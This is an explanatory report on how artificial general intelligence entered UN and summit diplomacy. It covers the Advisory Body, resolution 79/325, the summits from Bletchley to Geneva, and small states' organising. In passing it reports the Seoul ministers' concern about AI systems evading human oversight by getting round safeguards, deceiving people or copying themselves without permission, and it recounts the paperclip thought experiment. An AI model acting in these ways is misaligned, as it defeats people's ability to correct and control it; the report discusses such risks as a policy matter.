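# Artificial general intelligence in international policy dialogue, and who gets to shape it

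## How a technology reaches the agenda of the United Nations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses human performance across most cognitive tasks. For decades it interested mainly computer scientists, and later the companies trying to build it. Since 2023 governments have also discussed it, often under other names, in the General Assembly and the Security Council of the United Nations (UN), at a series of international summits, and in talks between the United States and China. Most of these governments have no leading AI company on their territory, so such meetings are one of the few places where they can influence the technology.

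### What the words mean

Several terms in the definition of AGI are ambiguous. "Most" does not specify which tasks count, "human performance" could mean that of an average adult or a specialist, and "matches" could refer to a test score or a job. The strongest models of late 2026 outperform nearly everyone at written mathematics and programming, so a person who counts tasks like these can reasonably say that AGI already exists. A person who wants a system that could take over an office job for a year, learn as it goes and notice when it needs help can reasonably say that it does not. The two might agree on every measured score, so better measurements alone will not settle whether AGI exists.

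Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Hardly anyone argues that it exists today, but people disagree about whether and when it will. The word is ambiguous because since September 2026 the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

Diplomats tend to prefer the phrase "frontier AI". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, takes its definition of the term from a 2023 British government paper. It defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The chapter mentions AGI as one source of the catastrophic risks that people associate with these systems.

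"Frontier AI" is a relative label. Some systems are always the most advanced, so nobody can deny that frontier AI exists, and a diplomat who uses the phrase takes no position on how close machines have come to matching people. AGI names a threshold, and a government that signs a text about it has more or less accepted that somebody could cross that threshold. This is probably a good part of why official texts avoid the term.

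American companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the strongest models, and Chinese companies build their closest rivals. The United States and China also dominate the computing power that training requires. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an expert report for the UN Secretary-General, found that none of the 100 largest high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and that only one African country had a cluster in the top 300. In 2021, two countries held half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies run.

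The first of these numbers holds only if China is not counted as a developing country, because China had machines near the top of the list in 2024. China does count itself as one in UN negotiations. The list is also only a proxy, since most of these clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. Renting processors from a cloud provider instead can be expensive, and was the main reason one company in the global South spent $70 million on a single three-month training run.

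### Who can raise a subject, and what follows

Any member state can propose an item for the agenda of the General Assembly, as can the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff. The Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, so Nauru's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Its resolutions to states are recommendations, so it cannot order anyone to stop training an AI model. But it sets the UN's budget, creates new UN bodies and gives them a mandate, the formal instruction that lets an international body do a task. It could, for example, set up a panel to study what AI models do.

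In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain with 167 states in favour, five against and five abstaining. Russia and the United States voted against it. Even with this majority, the outcome was a decision to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, as Bruun and colleagues report.

The Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The UN Charter requires every member state to carry out the Council's decisions, and where the Council finds a threat to peace it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Such decisions need at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can therefore each block any binding Council decision on AI.

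A member state may bring a dispute to the Security Council for discussion, and Article 99 of the Charter allows the Secretary-General to raise anything that in his opinion may threaten international peace. The route that has mattered for AI is the Council's presidency, which passes to a different member each month in English alphabetical order. The presiding state plans the month's programme and usually includes a debate on a subject it chooses. The Council must still adopt the agenda, but that vote is procedural, so the veto does not apply.

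The United Kingdom convened the first formal Security Council meeting on AI in 2023 and the United States the second in 2024. South Korea, an elected member at the time, convened an open debate in September 2025. According to Bruun and colleagues, states used the debate to exchange views on misuse, loss of human control and the Council's own role, not to reach decisions. The Council presidency therefore lets even an elected member put AI before the permanent five for a day, but gives it no control over what they do next.

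Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only states initiated the Assembly's resolutions on AI and the Council's work on it, but that the Secretary-General and the UN agencies did a lot to set the agenda. In 2024, the United States and China each promoted an Assembly resolution on AI, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. World leaders were also becoming more interested in AI. In the General Debate, the yearly round of national speeches in the Assembly, about 39 speeches touched on AI in 2023, compared with two mentions in 2017.

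Natorski's distinction between initiating and agenda-setting is less clear than it sounds, because a state may formally introduce a text whose main ideas came from an expert group that the Secretary-General assembled. This is roughly what happened in the UN's most consequential decision on AI so far.

### From an expert group to an Assembly resolution

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, as part of a plan for digital cooperation. He did not convene it until October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT had set off a rush of government initiatives. He needed no vote to create the body, and donors paid for it outside the UN's regular budget.

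According to *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the group had 39 members from 33 countries, whom Guterres picked from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity for 12 months. Several came from companies whose products they were discussing. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, was one of the two chairs, and Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were members. The other chair, Carme Artigas, had run digital policy in the Spanish government. Other members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on extreme risks from AI, academics from China, and a minister from the United Arab Emirates.

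Guterres's terms of reference for the High-level Advisory Body on AI were fairly bold. They allowed the body's second report, due by the end of August 2024, to include detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI. Some safety researchers have this type of agency in mind, with inspectors and enforcement powers, when they compare AI with nuclear energy.

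The members held 18 thematic sessions with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. In May 2024 they also had UN staff poll 348 AI specialists from 68 countries about harms they feared over the next 18 months. Of these specialists, 78 per cent were worried about damage to the information environment and 75 per cent about the use of AI by states in armed conflict. Fewer than half were worried about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, the item that covered loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system).

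Specialists from outside the Western group of states were more worried about unintended autonomy than Western ones, averaging 3.28 on a five-point scale against 2.95. This conflicts with the common idea that loss of control is a preoccupation of rich countries. But the staff invited people mostly through existing networks, and the poll's 18-month horizon leaves out whatever people expect in five years. The low ranking is therefore weak evidence of how seriously these specialists took AGI.

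The final report came out in September 2024. The members recommended seven things:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue, twice a year, among governments and other groups
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network for capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computing power, data and institutions
- a global fund for the same purpose
- a framework for the data that developers use to train AI
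- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The United Nations report did not propose an agency, and it gives two reasons. Nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. It is hard to tell whether the judgement about risks or the concerns about money and politics mattered more. The case for the cheaper proposals rested partly on fairness, since 118 states belonged to none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined.

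The members said a more powerful institution might become necessary if there were a prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, or if developers deployed systems that investigators could not trace back to a person, company or state. Another sign would be qualities that suggested the emergence of "superintelligence", which the members said today's systems did not have. The term "AGI" does not appear in the seven recommendations or in the chapter on a possible agency. The document's strongest safety concerns appear in a single mention of extinction in the summary, with a footnote to a 2023 public statement on AI risk, and in another footnote suggesting that a future dialogue could debate a ban on uncontrollable systems.

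The members recognized an objection to their position: AI moves fast, so a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. They answered that the scientific panel and the policy dialogue would prevent surprise. The panel could keep what they called a watching brief, with research on whether any of the thresholds was getting close, and states could use the dialogue to share reports of serious AI incidents. The case against an agency therefore rested partly on the panel and the dialogue working as an early warning system.

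On 22 September 2024, a UN summit adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The final report appeared that same month, so states cannot have built the Compact on it. The report's influence must have come through the interim report of December 2023 and briefings to member states over the following months.

Governments negotiated the Compact among themselves. Companies, researchers and civil society groups had their own consultations, which Natorski describes as a separate stream limited to updates and exchanges of views on the drafts. The G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, had insisted on a process led by states, in which all states could participate fully and equally. Talks over amendments continued until the day of approval.

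The Compact firmly commits to two of the seven recommendations, the panel and the dialogue. In place of the global fund, it only asks the Secretary-General to look into voluntary financing. The Advisory Body had estimated the need at between $350 million and $1 billion a year, less than one per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. The Compact contains none of the thresholds for an agency, and its commitments on AI do not mention AGI or superintelligence.

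Turning the two commitments into working instructions took another eleven months. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The table puts the Advisory Body's wording beside the Assembly's, as Bruun and colleagues report them.

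| | Advisory Body, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the panel assesses | "capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties" | "opportunities, risks and impacts" |
| What the dialogue is for | Best practices, compatible rules, voluntary reports of serious AI incidents, the panel's findings | International cooperation, best practices, sustainable development, narrower digital divides |
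| Military AI | Advice to states, including red lines for weapons | Outside both mandates |

The first row shows the loss of "capabilities", the word closest to the question of AGI, which is about what systems can do. This may have been only a drafting detail. The panel can still discuss capabilities under the heading of risks, but its members can no longer point to an explicit instruction to do so. The second row shows a bigger loss, because the Assembly's statement of the dialogue's purpose leaves out incident reports, which are one half of the early warning system. Of the subjects the Assembly listed for the dialogue, the closest to loss of control are safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems and human oversight of AI. The term "AGI" appears neither in that list nor in the sentence that sets the panel's subject.

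Some of this follows from how UN texts are written. Natorski finds that international documents on AI repeatedly present the technology as inevitable and as the start of a new era, and pair every opportunity with a risk. The pairing makes a text easier to agree on, because a state that wants computing power and a state that fears autonomous systems can each see its concern addressed. A term like AGI doesn't accommodate both sides in this way, so negotiators who want to avoid a vote have good reason to leave it out.

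Excluding military AI raises a different difficulty, because soldiers and civilians can use the same general-purpose system. This would be even more true of AGI. Under this mandate, the panel can study such a system as a civilian technology but must leave its use in war to other meetings.

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which means that no delegation asked for one, but not necessarily that all of them agreed. Four weeks later, in the Security Council debate that South Korea had convened, the United States rejected the Global Dialogue, arguing that centralised control of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

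## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

A government that does not want to wait for the UN General Assembly can call its own meeting, choose the subject and the guests, and draft the closing text. The United Kingdom did this in 2023, beginning a series of AI summits. Switzerland will host the fifth in 2027.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government began formal preparations in early September 2023 and opened the summit on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. According to its guidance note for the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials wanted about 100 participants from countries, companies, universities and civil society groups that had already thought about the subject.

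Officials also narrowed the subject to the risks of misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international processes.

The UK government's guest list for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes 27 other governments and 40 companies and related organisations. China attended, along with Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

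Twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) endorsed the summit's closing text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand was invited to the summit but joined the declaration only in October 2024. In the declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They referred to frontier AI and never used the term AGI. They also welcomed help for developing countries with AI capacity-building, so development was part of the summit series from the start, though not its main focus.

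AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the Bletchley summit took AGI seriously "at least implicitly". He means that governments were acting as if the leading companies might succeed in building it.

On the second day a smaller group discussed safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The countries were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The group did not include China or any African or Latin American state.

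### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the next summit, which was smaller. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list has 20 governments, including both hosts, compared with 28 at Bletchley.

Leaders and ministers signed separate texts, all in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same ten countries and the EU that had met about testing at Bletchley signed the leaders' declaration. They made safety one of three "interrelated goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity.

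The ministers' statement, a day later, has the most detailed language on loss of control in any of the summit texts. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a system able to evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the Paris summit. Thresholds are the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The signatories outnumber the governments on the participants list, probably because some ministers took part online.

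China attended in person but did not sign. However, a Chinese company was among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and made India co-chair. In January 2025, AFP reported that almost 1,000 people had invitations, including heads of state, company bosses, campaigners and artists (Firstpost, *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump*, 2025). The organisers counted participants from more than 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

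Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its priorities include wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and competitive markets. It contains nothing about frontier AI, catastrophic harm or loss of control. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and supported the UN's plans for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue.

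The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, while China signed it. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli reports that the two countries had very different reasons for refusing. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

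Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye signed at Bletchley but are also missing from the Paris list. Some may have refused to sign, but a government can also be missing for more mundane reasons.

Safety researchers held most of their discussions elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes hastily organised sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Delegates discussed the first full International AI Safety Report in a back room. Governments had commissioned this scientific review through the Bletchley process, and it had appeared a week before the summit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

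### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series to be held in the global South. Its declaration had more support than any before it. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later gave a total of 91. The endorsers included the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia.

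To get this agreement, the drafters kept the commitments light. The text covers skills, access to computing, energy efficiency, science and economic growth, and describes many of its initiatives as voluntary. Its passage on risk focuses on secure and trustworthy systems and recommends industry-led voluntary measures and technical fixes. The declaration also does not mention the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few countries and companies, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

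According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi cited a well-known thought experiment from safety research, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up all the world's resources. He concluded that AI needs clear human values and guidance. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil complained that a few countries and companies held the computing capacity and capital. Campaigners for an AGI agreement held their own coordination session in the city.

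The company pledges had changed as well. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish how they would measure severe risks. In New Delhi, one of their two commitments was to produce evidence for policymakers on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

### Did the longer guest list weaken the safety agenda?

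Caroli notes that bringing in more than 100 countries made agreement in Paris much harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh was mainly concerned about mixing subjects. He warned that a summit covering extreme risks, development and inclusion all at once would produce watered-down results on each, and he wanted countries with the relevant expertise to discuss safety through separate, narrower channels. There is some evidence that governments as a group have priorities other than safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue of July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety.

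In 2023 more than 100 civil society groups called the Bletchley summit a "closed door event" dominated by large technology companies, the Scottish news site NEN reported. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, records the criticism that the global South's representation there was "symbolic at best". In the critics' account, a few rich states and their companies set the first agenda, and the later summits corrected it.

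The table uses the number of African signatories as a crude measure of how far each text reached beyond the rich countries. It leaves out the EU and other organisations.

| Text | Countries that signed | African countries among them | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 3 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 10 | 0 | "broad range of risks" |
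| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 27 | 3 | "severe risks", including evading human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 7 | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | 12 | "potential security aspects" |

The summits' subject began to change before more countries were invited. In May 2024, at the smallest summit of the series, ten countries, nearly all of them rich, issued a declaration that put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. It also referred to the upcoming "AI Action Summit" in France, so France had already dropped "safety" from the name about eight months before AFP reported on the invitations.

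States without leading AI companies had not objected to the strong language either. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley and the passage on AI evading human oversight in Seoul. Paris had more signatories than Bletchley, but more than half of the countries that signed in Paris and not at Bletchley were EU members.

The pressure to remove safety language seems to have come from richer countries. Macron wanted investment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the United States had asked for a Paris text that did not mention existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), the environment or the UN. The final version left out existential risk but kept the environment and the UN, and the United States did not sign it. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the text with the mildest wording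 on risk of the five texts.

Ó hÉigeartaigh himself attributes the change to a wider shift in political priorities after the American election rather than to the guest list, which fits the dates better. But France may have planned a large summit and a broad subject together, and four meetings are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of a new US government. Nobody has tried to get 87 countries to sign the Seoul ministers' passage on loss of control, so a larger group might have weakened it anyway.

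The critics of Bletchley are right that a narrow group set its agenda. British officials chose the subject and the guests, and the G7 and three partners held the session on testing without anyone else. But the subject could still be important, and the UN's 2024 poll gave some sign that specialists outside the West shared the concern about loss of control.

Inviting more countries to the summits did not give the newcomers control of the agenda. At the New Delhi summit, Brazil raised the issue of concentrated computing power, but the declaration that Brazil and 86 other countries endorsed does not address it. The larger summits dropped the safety researchers' main concern without taking up the main complaint of the states that had been absent from Bletchley.

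A summit planned for November 2026 in Barbados, specifically on AI safety, is also some evidence that small and developing states stay interested in safety once they have a say. Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, were to host it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, a news report from shortly before the event. The report also mentions a call by Norway and Finland, supported by 32 states and the European Commission, for control of frontier models.

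### What a summit can do that the UN cannot

The first advantage of a summit is speed. The British government secured a signed declaration about two months after it began formal preparations. The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue almost two years after committing to it in September 2024.

A host can also choose its guests. The United Kingdom invited China to the main meeting at Bletchley but left it out of the session on testing, which no General Assembly committee could do to a member state.

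Finally, companies can make promises at a summit, whereas states adopt General Assembly resolutions. These promises have had some effect. Caroli found that many of the companies that signed in Seoul had kept their commitments by the time of the Paris summit, although none presented its safety framework there.

The summits' weaknesses come from the same informality. A summit has no mandate, so a host can drop whatever the previous one started. The Seoul ministers wanted proposals on risk thresholds in time for Paris, but the Paris statement contains none. The summits have no permanent staff to remind governments of what they promised. No state has a right to attend, so one that the host leaves out has nowhere to complain. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN's and other existing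 processes.

### Geneva, June 2027

Swiss officials say the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 should help set up "stable and effective processes" for global discussions, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). Invitations will go mainly to ministers responsible for AI rather than to heads of state. Other groups can take part in open consultations and events beforehand.

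In August 2026, the Swiss government chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of the 2027 Geneva summit. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to prepare the summit.

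Members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups thought this was too modest. They asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, wanted to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation, with minimal regulation.

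Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backed the motion, wrote in November 2026 that the government now recommended accepting it. In his Inside IT column, *Parldigi direkt*, he asks for international rules on extreme AI risks, similar to those for nuclear energy and major banks. He also asks for independent testing of models, since developers still largely test their own.

Even if the Swiss get such an agreement, the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, will be free to choose a different subject.

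## Small states organise at the UN

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI measured how many states the summits and similar initiatives had left out. It checked which of the 193 member states had joined each of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. These were the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), the G20's AI principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention.

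Seven states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The table divides those 118 by the regional groups that states use for UN elections. The Western group includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

| Regional group | Member states | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
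| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The seven states that had joined all seven initiatives were the members of the G7, and no others could have, because one of the initiatives was the G7 ministers' statement. The count of 118 states that had joined none is more informative, but the experts left out regional arrangements and the UN's own texts, and they counted a state that endorsed a finished text the same as one that drafted it. The count is also out of date. In 2024 only six African states had joined any of the seven initiatives, but 12 signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

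A footnote in the United Nations report lists subjects that matter to the excluded regions but that the main initiatives had neglected, including training data, access to computing power and AI in armed conflict.

Size is only part of the explanation. Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Pakistan each have more than 100 million people and were among the 118, while Rwanda and Singapore were not. But small countries make up most of the UN and have had their own association since 1992.

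### How the Forum of Small States works

Singapore helped to set up the Forum of Small States in New York and has chaired it ever since. The Forum has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) describes them as countries with populations "near or under 10 million", though Rwanda, a member, has about 14 million people.

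The Forum is an informal group whose members meet several times a year to exchange views. It has chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London, and takes no votes. If all 108 members voted the same way in the General Assembly, they would have a majority, though not the two-thirds that the UN Charter requires on important questions. But they don't negotiate as a bloc. When the Assembly drafts a resolution, Denmark works through the EU and Fiji through the G77, and the two may want different things.

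Lupel and colleagues found broad agreement among the members on international law and the value of the UN. Singapore helped to organise the roundtables they drew on, and its foreign minister wrote the foreword, so this picture may be slightly flattering. The agreement is also very general, since a state can believe in the UN Charter without having a view on how to govern AI.

In October 2022, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates and promotes the digital economy, launched the Forum's digital branch, Digital FOSS, in Geneva. IMDA's *Our Digital Future* lists the branch's aims as helping members with their digital transformation and supporting the UN's work, including what became the Global Digital Compact. ChatGPT came out five weeks after the launch, and AI soon became an important subject for the branch.

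Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, sat on the UN's Advisory Body. Singapore also hosted the body's third and final meeting on 28 and 29 May 2024, according to *AI Governance Day*, a publication of the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. Human Resources Online's *Singapore and Rwanda launch first AI playbook for small states* (2024) reports that Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister responsible for digital policy, later said her country had invited all the members to meet the Forum.

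On 30 May, ministers, ambassadors and officials from the digital branch held a closed-door dialogue in Singapore. Teo (2024), in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum*, reported consensus on the need for international cooperation. Participants wanted suitable regulations, standards and testing tools for AI, and wanted the Compact to address the circumstances small states share.

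The Forum's influence on the Advisory Body is hard to judge. The body's list of 47 consultations in 2024 includes the group of Latin American and Caribbean states but not the Forum. Its only entry for that week is a technology summit in Singapore. The final report was due three months later, so the members may already have settled much of it.

Small states had a more direct role in the negotiations between governments. Lupel and colleagues point out that Zambia and Sweden led the talks on the Compact, and Namibia was one of the two countries leading those on the Pact for the Future.

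### The AI Playbook for Small States

Singapore and Rwanda announced a joint guide for the Forum's members on the day of the Singapore dialogue and published it on 22 September 2024, the day states adopted the Compact. In May they had called it an "AI Governance Playbook" on the secure design, development, evaluation and implementation of AI systems, according to The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states* (2024). The published title did not include "Governance", and only one of the four chapters was mainly about risk.

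The change may reflect what the members wanted. Singapore asked everyone in the digital branch what they found difficult, and 24 other countries, from Bhutan to Zambia, gave feedback or material. IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) groups the answers under money and resources, small domestic markets, access to data, and a lack of expertise. Members also worried that global discussions of AI rules would overlook their views.

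The first chapter covers skills and infrastructure, mostly through national examples. Estonia trains a tenth of its public employees each year and wants 80 per cent of its population to have basic AI and data skills by 2030. Denmark has opened public datasets to companies and researchers, and Switzerland helped launch a network in January 2024 that shares supercomputers with researchers in other countries. IMDA suggests dedicated national data centres for sensitive computing and commercial cloud services for the rest.

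Cloud computing is cheaper than a national data centre, but it leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, quotes a regional AI developer who asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" A national data centre solves only part of this problem, because the country may still run a foreign model in it.

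In the second chapter, on adoption, IMDA advises governments with little money to start with the industries that already matter most to them. In Mauritius, drones monitor sugar cane fields and software picks out plants under stress. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so chatbots help call-centre nurses ask the right questions and identify urgent cases. Finland tested whether Finnish language models could speed up the drafting of laws. For small businesses, IMDA recommends sandboxes, controlled settings where a firm can try AI tools with help from the government or a larger company.

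The third chapter, on trust, covers safety risks. These include errors, bias and offensive output from AI models, and misinformation and cyberattacks by their users. IMDA suggests that governments start with existing laws, such as data protection, and add guidelines for industry where those laws fall short. It also recommends open-source testing kits, including two from Singapore. New Zealand contributes its guidance on generative AI for public agencies, and Malta contributes its lessons on AI ethics in schools. These measures suit a country that buys AI systems and wants to check them before use.

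The Playbook's last chapter covers cooperation among small states and with international organisations. Slovakia presided over the adoption of the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and the group that updated them in 2024. The UN Development Programme offers a fact-checking tool that Honduras, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia have used. Singapore runs one-week courses for senior officials and UN ambassadors, and separate ones for mid-level officials. More than 25 countries, less than a quarter of the Forum's members, took part between 2023 and the Playbook's publication.

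The Playbook does not use the terms AGI, superintelligence, frontier AI or loss of control. Its closest phrase is "safety and alignment R&D", one of nine items in a description of Singapore's framework for generative AI.

Singapore and Rwanda were aware of the issue, as four months earlier both had signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which has a passage on systems that evade human oversight. The Playbook probably omits the issue because it answers members' questions about using AI, and most members have no say over how companies train their models. Still, a government that only buys AI could use advice on what to ask a supplier about a model's autonomy, or whom to call when a system starts doing things nobody asked it to do.

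### What a small mission can cover

Lupel and colleagues note that small states have fewer career diplomats and specialists, so they cannot follow every subject on the international agenda. The General Assembly does much of its work each autumn in six main committees that meet in parallel. A mission with four diplomats cannot cover all six at once, and it may also need to send someone to the Security Council or a side event.

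AI is especially hard to follow because no single UN body is responsible for it. In a February 2024 survey, 44 UN bodies reported a total of 50 documents on AI governance. Within national governments, education ministries usually deal with UNESCO, telecommunications ministries with the ITU, and industry ministries with the UN's industrial agency. In a small government, knowledge of the subject may be split among three people who seldom meet.

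Few of these people have technical training. IMDA says one consequence of the members' difficulties is that officials need a better understanding of AI. Diplomats without technical colleagues to consult cannot easily judge whether a warning about loss of control over AI is serious or overblown, and neither can the ministries that instruct them.

Small states can also turn to outside briefings, which have sometimes worked very well. Lupel and colleagues credit non-governmental organisations with adding to small states' capacity in the negotiations on the High Seas Treaty and on funding for climate damage. But whoever gives the briefing also picks the subject and the experts. A mission that hears about AI only from a company, a campaign group or a large state has little to compare that account with.

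Small island states have dealt with the same shortage on climate change by pooling their diplomats. The Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, agreed on core positions and pressed them through different channels for three decades. One result was the fund for climate damage that governments set up in 2023. This approach may be harder to copy for AI. Rising seas threaten all the alliance's members in much the same way, whereas it's hard to name an AI policy that matters equally to Switzerland and Timor-Leste, which both contributed to the Playbook.

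Some small island governments are mainly asking for the means to take part. In September 2026 Sebastian Bastian, the innovation minister of the Bahamas, said that small island states should be part of global AI initiatives from the start. He warned that access to the technology would be of little use without the capacity to use and sustain it (The Tribune, *Bastian*, 2026).

### How Singapore, Rwanda and Estonia gained influence

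Small states often gain influence by chairing negotiations, partly because larger states find them less threatening. The chair usually writes the first draft, sets the deadlines, and learns what each delegation will accept by talking to it. Ireland and Kenya, which chaired the talks on the UN's 2030 development goals, told delegations to concentrate on a limited number of changes to the draft, which gave the two countries a lot of control over the result.

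Singapore has used this method for decades. The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the conference that produced the UN's 1982 law of the sea convention. From 2021 to 2025, Singapore chaired a UN working group on information technology security, as The Straits Times' *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* recounts.

In 2025 Singapore also hosted more than 100 AI experts, who agreed on a set of research priorities for AI safety, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Singapore has the resources to do this. Its government has put over S$1 billion into its AI strategy, and American and Chinese technology companies both run AI projects in the country. Singapore has also joined a US-led pact on AI supply chains.

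Estonia has only about 1.4 million people, but it is known for its expertise in cyber defence. It suffered a large cyberattack in 2007 and hosts NATO's centre of expertise on the subject. With this reputation it won a seat on the Security Council for 2020 and 2021, and it used its presidency to hold the Council's first formal meeting on cyber issues. This experience probably helped it become co-chair, with El Salvador, of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

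Rwanda is much poorer than the other two, so wealth is not strictly necessary. Its government has made AI skills a national priority and has been good at finding partners. It worked with Carnegie Mellon, an American university, to open a campus in Kigali, and adapted a World Economic Forum framework for its health chatbots. Rwanda also attended the Bletchley summit, and it shares credit for the Playbook through its partnership with Singapore.

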